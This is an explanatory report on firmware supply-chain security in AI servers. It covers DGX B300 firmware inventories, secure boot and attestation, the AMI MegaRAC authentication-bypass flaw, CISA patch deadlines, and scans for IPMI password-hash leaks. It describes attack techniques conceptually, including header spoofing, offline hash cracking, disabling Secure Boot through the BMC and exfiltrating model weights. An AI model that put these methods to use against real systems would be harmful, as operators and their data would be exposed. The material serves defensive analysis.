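# Firmware and hardware supply-chain trust in AI infrastructure

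## The computers and firmware inside an AI server

Firmware is software stored on a chip in the device it controls. It often runs before the operating system starts or beneath it. Besides its main processors, a server has dozens of smaller computers that handle power, cooling, networking, storage and remote access. Each runs firmware from a chip designer, a specialist firmware company or the server's manufacturer. The server's owner seldom sees the source code, and the operating system can monitor little of what these computers do. Supply-chain trust here means having good reason to believe that the parts are genuine and run the firmware their makers released, with fixes for known flaws installed.

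Security engineers worried about this well before the current AI boom. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, noted that one system may contain "tens or hundreds of microcontrollers" with programmable firmware. NIST issued the final text in May 2018 as Special Publication 800-193, and the trade press still treats it as the standard for data centres. For example, Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* bases its advice on it. AI has mostly changed the scale of deployment and the value of what runs on the servers. A developer may train one model across thousands of near-identical servers, so a flaw in one type of small chip recurs thousands of times in the same building.

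### One eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a useful example because the company publishes its parts list and firmware guides. The server weighs 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts. NVIDIA lists two Intel CPUs, eight GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI work), two NVLink switch chips that connect the GPUs, ten network cards of two kinds, ten solid-state drives and twelve power supplies. The CPUs, their memory and the operating system make up the host, which is the server's main computer. Administrators control the server remotely through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate small computer that is always on.

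| Component | Number | What its firmware does | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host boot firmware | One image for two CPUs | Starts the processors and memory, then loads the operating system | All of the host's memory |
| BMC | One for the host, one for the GPU tray, one on each BlueField-3 card | Controls power, fans, remote console, boot media and updates | The host's start-up and the firmware of other parts |
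| GPU | 8 | Sets up the chip, its memory and its power levels | Models and data in GPU memory |
| NVLink switch | 2 | Carries traffic between GPUs | Intermediate results of a computation |
| ConnectX-8 network card | 8 | Carries traffic to other servers | Everything a training job sends over the network |
| BlueField-3 card | 2 | Handles the storage and management networks, with an operating system of its own | Stored data in transit and management traffic |
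| Drive | 10 | Places, retrieves and sometimes encrypts data | Everything on the drive |
| Power supply | 12 | Regulates voltage | The server's ability to run |
| Programmable logic | 4 boards' worth, plus one larger chip | Connects and sequences other parts at power-on | Whether the machine starts at all |
| Security chips | A TPM and seven external roots of trust | Store keys and measurements; check other parts' firmware | The evidence on which later checks rely |

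The host's boot firmware, which starts the machine and loads its operating system, follows the UEFI standard. Most manufacturers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source code base. Much of this code stops running once the operating system takes over, but Regenscheid notes that some stays in memory and can run while the machine is in use.

Processor makers usually add a small security processor beside the host CPU. *Platform Firmware Resiliency*, an online guide to UEFI firmware with almost the same title as NIST's, says Intel's version takes part in start-up and may help verify the boot firmware. The guide adds that the security processor's firmware can share a flash chip with the boot firmware. That would explain why such an important part can lack its own line in an update table.

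Besides the code that runs on the card itself, a network card or GPU may hold an expansion ROM, which is firmware that the host CPU loads and executes during boot. The card supplier's code then runs on the host CPU before the operating system starts.

The BMC has the widest reach of the small computers. *Lights Out*, Moore's set of slides on the security of these controllers, describes a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash and accounts. It boots as soon as mains power arrives, before any host firmware runs, and keeps running after the host shuts down. Administrators give it commands through two standard interfaces, IPMI and the newer Redfish, and the DGX B300 supports both. A single login can give control of the keyboard, screen, boot media, power and firmware updates.

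A B300 has at least four of these controllers, because the GPU tray and each BlueField-3 card have their own. NVIDIA's *Managing Firmware* describes an installer with separate switches for updating a BlueField-3 card's BMC, operating system and network firmware. It also tells administrators to change the card's default BMC password.

Regenscheid includes power supplies and some fans in the list of computers because they can contain a microcontroller and firmware. Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms*, part of an international scheme for certifying security products, lists the power supply as a typical component. Moore's diagram of the management bus shows the power supply, network card and GPU on the same wires as the BMC, which queries each of them and processes the replies.

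### Counting the items

NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists firmware in 21 rows, 15 for the motherboard tray and 6 for the GPU tray. The rows include parts from Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron as well as NVIDIA. Each row covers one kind of part, so a single row covers all twelve power supplies. That row contains three version numbers.

The sample output in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* comes closer to counting the physical parts. It has 70 entries, including eight GPUs, eight ConnectX-8 cards and twelve power supplies. Eight of the 70 are data stores on the GPUs that the ordinary GPU update cannot change. The list omits the ten drives and the TPM, a security chip that holds keys and records of start-up. The server therefore has 21 kinds of item, or somewhat more than 70 individual items.

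NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has 25 rows for the older DGX B200. Several of these rows exist only because NVIDIA buys the same kind of part from different companies, such as power supplies from Delta and LiteOn or data drives from Kioxia and Samsung. Two servers of the same model may therefore need different firmware.

The sample B300 output also has an "Up-To-Date" column, in which 23 of the 70 entries read "No", including those for all twelve power supplies. In all 23 cases, the update package contained no version to compare with, so "No" can mean "unknown" as well as "old". A "Yes" can also be wrong, because the version usually comes from the controller itself. Moore notes that compromised BMC firmware can report any version.

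Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a server has 20 firmware items and that each is up to date with probability 0.95. If the items are independent, the probability that all of them are up to date is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If each of 20 items in a server has an independent 95% chance of being current, nearly two servers in three will have something out of date, even though each item looks well maintained on its own. With 70 items, only about 3% of servers will be fully current. For a 95% chance that all 20 items are current, each would need to be current about 99.7% of the time.

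Independence is a poor assumption, though, and can make the estimated share of fully current servers too high or too low. The average stays at one stale item per server (20 × 0.05) however the failures are related, but the way those items are spread across servers can change. If all 20 items always went stale together, 95% of servers would be entirely current and 5% entirely stale. If each server had exactly one stale item, no server would be entirely current.

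Some firmware in an AI server is updated as a bundle, and some is updated separately. NVIDIA puts most motherboard firmware into one package, so an administrator updates those components together or not at all. Other components need their own updates. NVIDIA's *Updating BlueField-3 Firmware* describes a separate download and installation for those cards, and its *Updating Firmware for Individual Motherboard Tray Components* requires repeating the power-supply procedure for each of the other eleven units. On one of Lenovo's compute trays, administrators update the ConnectX-8 board from the tray's operating system rather than through the BMC. Outdated firmware is probably concentrated in components that need these extra steps, and in the same components on every server in the fleet. This helps attackers, because a method that works on one server will tend to work on many others.

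### What the standard checks can establish

Suppose version 7 of a BMC's firmware has a serious flaw, which the vendor repairs in version 8. An attacker wants to put version 7 back on the machine, and both versions are genuine.

The vendor has signed both. To sign a firmware file, the vendor runs it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and uses a secret key to produce a signature over that fingerprint. The device holds the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the firmware is any good. Version 7 therefore passes the check, and so would malicious firmware signed with a stolen key.

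Secure boot repeats the signature check whenever the machine starts, and each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. (Capitalised, "Secure Boot" means the UEFI version.) The chain has to begin with a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct. The B300's inventory lists seven small chips that serve as roots of trust for parts such as the BMC, the boot firmware and the NVLink switches. NVIDIA calls them external roots of trust, or ERoTs. Secure boot can keep unsigned code from starting, but it doesn't stop version 7 from starting or prevent an attacker from exploiting version 7's flaw once it is running.

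Measured boot keeps a record and blocks nothing. Before each stage runs, the stage before it computes its hash and adds that hash to a register in a protected chip such as the TPM:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next stage)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on everything before it, so code that runs later cannot put the register back to a clean value without restarting the machine. Version 7 boots, but it leaves its fingerprint behind. Somebody still has to look at it.

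Attestation lets another party, the verifier, check which firmware a device runs. The device signs a statement of its identity and firmware measurements, and includes a fresh random number from the verifier so that nobody can replay an old answer. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the manufacturer's published hashes of approved firmware. Attestation therefore shows which firmware the device holding a particular key measured. A machine running version 7 passes if the manufacturer still lists that version as approved.

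It also matters which measurements the report includes. Components commonly deliver their measurements through a protocol called SPDM. According to NVIDIA's change log, the overall report in a past B300 release omitted one ConnectX-8 measurement, which a verifier could get only by requesting it by number. Attestation also supports confidential computing, in which a customer's work runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter it.

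Anti-rollback protection can block version 7. The device stores a minimum version number in memory that can only count upward, and it rejects any older firmware, even if it is validly signed. This provides no protection until the vendor raises the minimum. Raising it also prevents operators from returning to version 7 if version 8 has problems. Operators do downgrade firmware; NVIDIA's change log has a clean-up instruction for every BMC downgrade.

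NIST groups these mechanisms under three aims. Protection prevents unauthorised changes to firmware and important settings, mainly through signed updates. Detection finds corruption that got past the protection. Recovery restores a good copy. *Signed Recovery* applies this scheme to UEFI firmware. It classes Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the boot firmware at start-up, as detection, and has recovery code verify the replacement image before using it. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the protection by feeding a bad image to the recovery process.

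Regenscheid extends all three aims to what he calls critical data, which includes settings such as whether Secure Boot is on and the order in which a machine tries its boot devices. People discussing signatures often overlook this part of the scheme. Firmware can reject malformed changes to these settings, but he warns that attackers may use the proper interface to make changes that are well formed but wrong.

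Under the scheme, a whole server counts as Resilient only when all its critical devices meet all the guidelines, according to AMI, a company that sells BMC and boot firmware to server makers. Detection can also fail in mundane ways. Until GPU-tray release 1.6.00, a B300's inventory could still show a ConnectX-8 card's health as "OK" after the card had dropped into recovery mode.

### How a fix reaches a running server

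A firmware fix usually passes through several companies. The code may begin in an open-source project or with a specialist vendor. The server maker adapts it to each model, tests it and publishes an update. The operator then has to install the update and restart the affected hardware.

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its offensive security team analyzed a widely used BMC firmware package from AMI without the source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Two NVIDIA researchers presented the work in 2023. The team sent its technical reports to AMI, which prepared patches and coordinated fixes with the server makers that use its code. NVIDIA warned its own customers before that process finished by issuing its own CVEs, the public catalogue numbers for vulnerabilities, in parallel with AMI's.

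Old code can make the path very long. According to NVIDIA's change log for the B300, GPU-tray release 1.5.00 fixed one vulnerability with a 2019 CVE number and two with 2021 numbers, all of which NVIDIA had identified in the preceding release, 1.4.30. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* ties release 1.5.00 to mid-2026. The B300 probably incorporated older code whose flaws were already public, though NVIDIA doesn't identify the code. The product is much newer than 2019, so NVIDIA can't have held back a B300 patch for seven years.

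When another company builds the server, GPU firmware also passes through that company. Dell repackages NVIDIA's update for the board that carries the GPUs, and Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail* describes a resulting problem. When the server is off, the GPU board doesn't appear in the BMC's inventory. The update checks that inventory first and stops if the board is missing.

Operators of large clusters also have to coordinate firmware versions across many products. NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026) lists firmware versions for its SuperPOD clusters, including those for the power supplies and switches in the racks of some models. Firmware versions change quickly. NVIDIA's change log already includes a newer B300 BMC version than the 26.08.1 guide does, and it fixes a security vulnerability. In 2018, by contrast, NIST wrote when announcing its guidelines that owners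 might update a device's firmware "rarely or never" in its lifetime.

Installing new firmware on the B300's motherboard tray takes about 35 minutes if the updates run in parallel, or an hour and 49 minutes if they run one after another. The GPU tray takes another 11 minutes. The tool then prints a message that the update was successful, but the old firmware is still running. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* prescribes a BMC reset for the BMC and a full system reset for the boot firmware and the GPU tray. New firmware for the programmable logic and the ERoTs, the chips that check other chips, takes effect only after somebody removes all mains power by unplugging every power supply or switching off the outlets remotely.

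Restarting a server is routine for a web service, since other servers can take over in the meantime. It is more disruptive for a large training job, which typically spreads one model across all the GPUs. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so one missing server stalls the rest. The operator then restarts the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats any work done after it was saved. Halting a thousand eight-GPU B300 servers for an hour wastes 8,000 GPU-hours, not counting the repeated work.

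Restarts can also cause faults. NVIDIA's change log lists ConnectX-8 cards that failed to initialise after an abrupt warm reset, and others that disappeared from monitoring after a power cycle. An operator with spare servers can update a few machines at a time, but will run mixed versions for a while. Waiting for the next planned pause costs less but leaves the known flaw in place until then. The same log lists a GPU firmware bug that appeared after about 60 days of continuous running, so at least some of these machines go two months without a restart.

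### What an attacker gains

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually the most valuable thing on the server for an AI developer. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model without paying for the training. The GPUs in a B300 hold 2.3 terabytes in total, enough for a very large model, and the weights also pass through drives, host memory and network cards on the way to the GPUs. Compromised firmware in any of those places might be able to read the weights, though some parts can access much more than others. The size of the weights is less of an obstacle to theft than it sounds, because the BMC's own network port runs at one gigabit per second and can send a terabyte in a little over two hours. That traffic would not be visible to software on the host.

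Cloud providers face a further problem because they rent the same hardware to different customers. After taking control of a BMC, NVIDIA's team opened a command shell on the host without any user's credentials and found the host's disk unencrypted. On a rented machine, that disk could have held a customer's data. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* describes how an attack could also spread, since GPU clouds connect thousands of servers through shared management networks and one compromised BMC could offer a route to others. The article does not report that this has happened in an AI cluster.

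Sabotage may be the hardest of these to recognise, since it can look identical to an accidental fault. NVIDIA has fixed firmware problems that caused such faults without any attacker. Power-management settings on the B300's GPU tray allowed rare memory and data errors. A wrong default power profile in the NVLink switches slowed communication between GPUs. One BMC version let fan speeds drop unexpectedly. An attacker who could set the same values deliberately could spoil or slow a training run, and engineers would reasonably suspect the hardware or their own code first. Cruder damage is also possible, and Regenscheid warns that a firmware attack can leave a machine unusable until its original manufacturer reprograms it.

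Finally, compromising the firmware gives an attacker more time. After a break-in, administrators normally erase the disk and reinstall the operating system. Moore points out that this rewrites only the host's disk, and that even replacing the disk leaves the BMC's flash memory untouched. An attacker in the firmware is still there when the clean system starts. Removing the attacker requires rewriting that flash by a route the attacker doesn't control, or replacing the part. On the B300, the BMC is on a module that a technician can swap, but the server has dozens of other items to check.

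## The AMI MegaRAC flaw and the deadlines for patching it

On 25 June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2024-54085 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have used. The flaw was in MegaRAC SPx, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. It let anyone who could reach an affected controller over the network become its administrator without a password. Eclypsium, the firmware security company that discovered the flaw, says in its article *A Historic First* that no BMC flaw had entered the catalog before.

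### How an outsider could pass for the host

Administrators send Redfish commands to a BMC over the management network and have to log in. Software on the host can also send them over an internal link called the Redfish Host Interface, and MegaRAC could accept requests on that link without a password. The firmware therefore had to determine which route each request had taken.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* traces the flaw to how MegaRAC decided whether a request came from the host. MegaRAC read an address from one of the request's headers, the labelled lines of text that accompany every web request, and treated the request as the host's if that address matched the stored address of the internal link. The BMC's web server was supposed to fill in the address, but whoever sends a request can also write its headers.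 The sender's value remained alongside the genuine one, and MegaRAC checked the sender's.

On one server model, Eclypsium used the flaw to create a new administrator account, which an attacker could then use to log in like any other administrator. The company says the flaw could also lead to ransomware, endless reboots and damage from excess voltage, but the test it describes ended with the new account.

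AMI rated the flaw's severity 10.0 out of 10. Eclypsium's score drops only to 9.4 when the BMC is reachable only from an internal network. Software running on the host can also exploit the flaw over the internal link to the BMC, so a firewall around the management network doesn't block every attack.

In July 2023 Eclypsium disclosed an earlier MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2023-34329, that also let an attacker skip the login by forging a header, along with a second flaw that allowed code injection through Redfish. AMI patched both. While building on that work, Eclypsium found that the patch had fixed the original problem but that a new bypass with much the same effect had appeared. Eclypsium could not tell whether the fix was incomplete or a change elsewhere had caused the new bypass, because several internal components interact at that point in the code. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability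 Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* also reported the question as open.

The flaw was the eighth in a series of MegaRAC flaws that Eclypsium began publishing in December 2022. The earlier ones included weak protection of stored passwords and default credentials for a root shell, which gives complete control of the BMC's operating system.

### One supplier's code in many brands

Most owners of a MegaRAC controller have never dealt with AMI. Eclypsium says more than a dozen manufacturers are affected. SecurityWeek lists ASUS, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and NVIDIA among the users of AMI's BMC products. It also lists Dell, but Network World reported that Dell had confirmed its systems were unaffected because they use Dell's own iDRAC controller.

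A machine's brand is a poor guide to whether it has the flaw. The storage company NetApp uses MegaRAC in its StorageGRID appliances, and NetApp (2025) found four models affected and four others safe because they ran different BMC firmware versions. The flaw affects AMI's version 12 before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5, but server makers usually number their own builds differently, so an owner can't just look up AMI's version number on the machine.

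Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on three products, with evidence of varying strength. It tested HPE's Cray XD670 with firmware versions 1.09 and 1.13 on physical servers, and with version 1.17 in an emulator, which is software that imitates the hardware. It tested an ASUS RS720A-E11-RS24U only in an emulator. It read the code for an unnamed ASRock Rack device without running it.

HPE's XD670 server has eight NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs, and Network World describes its use for AI and high-performance computing. The flaw was therefore in the management controller of a machine that companies buy to train large models, although nobody has publicly reported an attack on one.

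AMI released its patch on 11 March 2025, and some manufacturers were much quicker than others to build it into their own firmware.

| Company | Event | Date in 2025 | Days from AMI's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | Date on fixed XD670 firmware, version 1.19 | 29 January | 41 before |
| AMI | Public release of the patch | 11 March | 0 |
| Lenovo | Advisory available when Eclypsium published its findings | March | Within 3 weeks |
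| NetApp | First products confirmed as affected | 4 April | 24 |
| NetApp | Still no fixed firmware | 9 April | 29 |
| ASUS | UAE government alert about its servers | 25 April | 45 |

HPE's early date comes from Cyware's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray Servers Poses Authentication Bypass Threat* (2025). It may be the date HPE finished the firmware, since Eclypsium still described version 1.17 as the latest and Network World placed the release in March. HPE had evidently prepared a fix before the flaw became public. GCVE's (2025) copy of the CVE record shows that AMI reserved the number on 28 November 2024, which left about three and a half months to work on the flaw privately.

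NetApp had no new firmware for customers to install when it updated its advisory on 9 April. It advised them to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict access with a firewall. NetApp was still investigating several other products, five of which were later listed as affected in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. In April, Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC* described manufacturers' fixes as "slowly trickling out".

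### What the KEV listing proves

CISA adds a flaw to the catalog when it has a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the catalog, says the evidence can come from security companies, government partners, incident response or commercial feeds, some of which include detections on decoy machines. A listing doesn't mean CISA is seeing attacks at the time.

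The listing is good evidence that somebody has used the MegaRAC flaw outside a laboratory. CISA's announcement doesn't identify a victim or attacker, or give a date or the number of compromised servers. The catalog entry lists use by ransomware groups as "Unknown". Eclypsium argues that state-backed groups have reason to attack BMCs in AI data centres. This is plausible, but Eclypsium sells products for protecting BMCs and offers no evidence about who exploited this flaw. In March it knew of no attacks but warned that an exploit would not be hard to write.

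The number of servers at risk is also uncertain. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers on the public internet in March 2025. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 4,110 devices that appeared to run MegaRAC in its *July 2 Advisory*. Censys inferred the product from security certificates and could not see firmware versions, so some of those devices may already have had the patch. The companies searched in different ways, so the higher count doesn't show that exposure grew. Neither count includes controllers on internal networks, which an intruder already inside the network could reach.

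### What NVIDIA's researchers had already found

NVIDIA's offensive security team had shown that AMI's firmware had many problems besides the header check. The 18 vulnerabilities and nine exploits described earlier came from work on a firmware image taken from a device, but NVIDIA doesn't name the server model or firmware version. Its article shows the BMC dashboard of a DGX H100, an eight-GPU NVIDIA server, but doesn't say that the team attacked one.

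Eclypsium called the research "recent" in 2025, but the team presented it in 2023, well before CVE-2024-54085 was disclosed. The tests are therefore not evidence about that flaw or about current firmware.

Several of the weaknesses could be used together. The BMC took slightly longer to reject a username when its first letters were right, so an attacker could work out a valid name from response times. The attacker could then use a long-known IPMI weakness to get a hash of that user's password and guess the password offline. After logging in, the team could query the user database, where the firmware stored encrypted passwords next to their decryption keys.

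An attacker could exploit one flaw without logging in. The firmware copied text from a login attempt into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length, so text that was too long could overwrite the memory next to it and make the BMC run the attacker's code. NVIDIA found that the firmware lacked the defences against this that are standard in modern operating systems, such as placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory, and its team turned the flaw into a working exploit without much difficulty.

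The team also used the BMC to turn off Secure Boot on the host, through another interface that let the BMC write directly to the flash chip holding the host's boot settings. An attacker then doesn't need to forge a signature, because the next start-up no longer requires one. Regenscheid had warned about this kind of settings change.

### Who has to patch, and how fast

US policy on these controllers began in June 2023, when CISA (2023) and the National Security Agency issued voluntary joint guidance on hardening BMCs. They warned that organisations often overlooked strong credentials, firmware updates and separate management networks. According to SecurityWeek, one reason the agencies gave was that operators maintain BMC firmware separately from the rest of the server.

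CISA can also issue binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must follow. BOD 22-01, from 2021, required agencies to fix each flaw in the KEV catalog by a set date, normally two weeks after listing for recent flaws. The MegaRAC deadline was 16 July 2025, three weeks after CISA listed the flaw and 127 days after AMI released its patch. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that could not patch in time had to remove the machine from its network or isolate it. When the flaw was in a component of another company's product, CISA told agencies to get the patch from that company. A NetApp customer therefore still depended on NetApp for a patch after AMI had released its own. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

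CISA's *BOD 23-02*, issued the day before the joint guidance, gives an agency 14 days to act after it discovers a management interface open to the internet or CISA reports one. The agency must move the interface to an internal network or put a separate access control in front of it. The rule covers server controllers such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC. According to the implementation guidance, the access control must be separate to protect against flaws in the interface itself. With the MegaRAC flaw, for example, a strong administrator password gave no protection once the BMC had treated an outsider as its host.

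CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) changed the patching rules on 10 June 2026. The deadline for patching a flaw now depends on whether the affected machine is reachable from outside, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The directive replaced BOD 22-01, as Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, but kept the catalog.

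CISA has rated the MegaRAC flaw automatable and its effect total. DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, reproduce the full table of deadlines, from which these are the rows for flaws with those two ratings:

| Reachable from outside? | In the KEV catalog? | Deadline in calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3, with forensic triage |
| No | Yes | 3, with forensic triage |
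| Yes | No | 3 |
| No | No | 60 |

Forensic triage means checking whether attackers have already compromised the machine. The MegaRAC entry still shows the 2025 deadline and "No" for triage. Under the new table, a similar flaw listed on 25 June would have to be patched by 28 June rather than 16 July. Moving the BMC to an internal network would not extend the deadline, although it would still reduce the risk.

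Agencies have to meet these deadlines within 180 days of the directive, by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules. Private AI developers have to meet the deadlines only if a contract requires it, and the directive probably doesn't cover most of the world's AI servers.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires a manufacturer that learns of active exploitation of a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and the broader duty to fix vulnerabilities without delay applies from 11 December 2027.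 The Act covers software sold as a component as well as finished products, so AMI and the server maker would probably both have to report an attack on firmware like MegaRAC once each knew of it. Users could learn of attacks sooner, but the reporting deadlines don't set a time limit for repairs.

### Whether firmware can meet a three-day deadline

Installing the update may be the easy part of patching, and it could fit within three days even if it requires downtime. An operator updating 1,000 servers like the B300, 50 at a time, would need just under 12 hours if each batch took 35 minutes, NVIDIA's figure for a whole motherboard tray. Some of that work might not interrupt a training job, since new BMC firmware needs only a BMC reset, but Eclypsium warns that patching this flaw does require downtime.

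Before patching, an operator needs fixed firmware from the manufacturer. An XD670 owner had a fix available by the time the flaw became widely known, and could probably have met a three-day deadline. A StorageGRID owner still had nothing to install 29 days after AMI's release. The difference came from how long each manufacturer took to supply a fix, which an operator can influence when choosing suppliers but not once a three-day deadline has started.

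Operators also need time to test updates. Eclypsium's *Enterprise Best Practices for Firmware Updates* notes that organisations may lack tools to test them safely or even to list the firmware in their machines. Eclypsium also finds that new servers almost always arrive with old firmware, so they need updates too.

Past patching rates give little reason to expect that agencies will meet the deadlines. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's annual breach report, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix was 43 days. Those figures cover all kinds of software, and firmware is unlikely to be patched faster. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred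 agencies could meet a three-day deadline. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) points out that the deadlines are shorter than those of most mature companies and include weekends.

CISA responds that few flaws are urgent. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. That should free staff for the urgent ones. It helps less with BMC flaws, because a single one can require updating every server of several brands. In 2026 runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* announced further flaws in MegaRAC and seven other BMC products. If attackers began to exploit any of these flaws, operators could have to rush out updates on that scale.

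A short deadline still makes sense because attackers move quickly. They exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities, but CISA found that half of those were attacked within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days. CISA added the MegaRAC flaw to the KEV catalog 106 days after AMI released its patch. An owner who waited for the listing and then patched within three days would have left the controller vulnerable for more than three months.

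That is why the triage requirement matters, and for firmware it may be harder to meet than the patching deadline. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, CISA recommends preserving evidence held in memory and then patching within 24 hours of the listing, analysing the evidence on the second day and finishing a report by the end of the third. A BMC update normally ends with a reset, which erases the controller's memory. Security software on the host cannot read that memory beforehand, and an attacker with full control of the BMC can alter its logs. Eclypsium recommends looking for newly created accounts, but a careful intruder could avoid leaving any. To rule out such an intruder, the owner would need to read the BMC's flash chip on every affected server, by a route that doesn't rely on the BMC, before installing the update.

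## Internet and internal scans of management controllers in 2026

In 2026, HD Moore found a weakness on tens of thousands of management controllers. Unlike the MegaRAC flaw, which AMI could patch, this weakness has no patch, because the IPMI standard requires the behaviour that causes it. Moore co-founded runZero, whose software finds and identifies devices on networks. He presented the study, *Lights Out*, at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2026. *Lights Out* combines a scan of the public internet, a sample of devices on company networks and a search for new flaws in firmware from 40 vendors.

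### How Moore found and counted the controllers

Moore started with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and ran 79 queries, each for one class of device. The queries matched details such as the title of a login page or the name in a security certificate, because searching by port number alone returned mostly irrelevant results. A search for one port returned 10,400 results, of which only 511 contained the text that identified the right product. The combined list had 170,869 addresses, of which 126,151 responded to the scanner.

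Some of these were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and record attacks. The scanner used nine tests to detect them. One checked for certificates that named the device as a honeypot. Others checked for implausible machines, such as a single address that resembled two brands of BMC or had 12 or more open ports. Moore chose 12 because a limit of ten would have excluded some real controllers, and dropped two other tests because they flagged genuine devices that shared an address. The tests classified 27,796 hosts, or 22%, as honeypots. The scanner ran no further checks on those hosts, but Moore kept them in the total. Any honeypot that passed all nine tests was counted as a real device.

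Of the 126,151 hosts, 40,634 answered IPMI commands, and 24,129 returned a password-derived hash before login. Those 24,129 are 59.4% of the hosts that answered IPMI, 24.5% of the hosts that aren't decoys, and 19.1% of all hosts. The first percentage is the most relevant to someone running a BMC with IPMI switched on, but it doesn't apply to exposed management devices in general because most of them don't answer IPMI.

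Moore ran the same checks on an anonymised sample of 130,448 devices on internal networks, all but 18 of them BMCs. Kerner (2026) reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that the sample came from runZero's customers.

| What the device does | Internet hosts | Share of 126,151 | Internal devices | Share of 130,448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers IPMI | 40,634 | 32.2% | 72,996 | 56.0% |
| Leaks a password hash | 24,129 | 19.1% | 61,817 | 47.4% |
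| Uses predictable or fixed session numbers | 20,071 | 15.9% | 29,149 | 22.4% |
| Accepts a login with no username | 7,614 | 6.0% | 3,239 | 2.5% |
| Completes a session with no password | 697 | 0.6% | 1,576 | 1.2% |

The last row would be far larger if Moore had relied on advertised features. On the internet, 20,017 hosts advertised the no-password option, but only 697 completed a session with it. The count of logins without a username may be too high, because a BMC can accept such a login but give it no privileges.

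Moore's slides also contain a second internet snapshot, of 125,430 devices. More hosts answered IPMI (50,945) and fewer leaked hashes (23,288) than in the first snapshot, so a percentage that combines counts from both would be meaningless. Kerner describes a search that combined Shodan with IPMI probes of the whole internet, which would explain the extra hosts. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported that as many as 75,000 exposed BMCs had the hash weakness. Moore's slides don't support that figure, since fewer than 75,000 hosts answered IPMI in either snapshot.

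A scan by researchers at Lava came much closer to Moore's count. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reported in July that Lava had found 36,872 internet-facing interfaces running IPMI, of which 24,650 leaked hashes. The share leaking hashes was 66.9%, compared with Moore's 59.4%, but the two counts of leaking hosts differ by only 521. A large error in either count is therefore unlikely, although both would include any decoy that neither team detected.

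### Why IPMI gives a password hash to anyone who asks

IPMI 2.0 dates from 2004. To log in, the administrator's software (the client) and the BMC exchange messages in a fixed order. They first agree on algorithms and session numbers. The client then sends a username and a random number. The BMC looks up that user's password and replies with a code:

code = HMAC(K, SIDc ‖ SIDm ‖ Rc ‖ Rm ‖ GUID ‖ role ‖ user).

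HMAC computes a hash from data and a secret key, K, which here is the user's password. SIDc and SIDm are the two sides' session numbers, Rc and Rm are their random numbers, GUID identifies the server, and role is the level of access the client has requested. The client doesn't have to prove that it knows the password until its next message.

The code lets a client that has the password check that the BMC has it too, but the BMC sends the same code to a client without the password. An attacker knows every input except K, and can try passwords on another computer until one of them produces the code. These guesses never reach the BMC, so it can't lock the account, and Moore points out that it has no login attempt to record. The attacker needs a valid username, but many products ship with a standard one.

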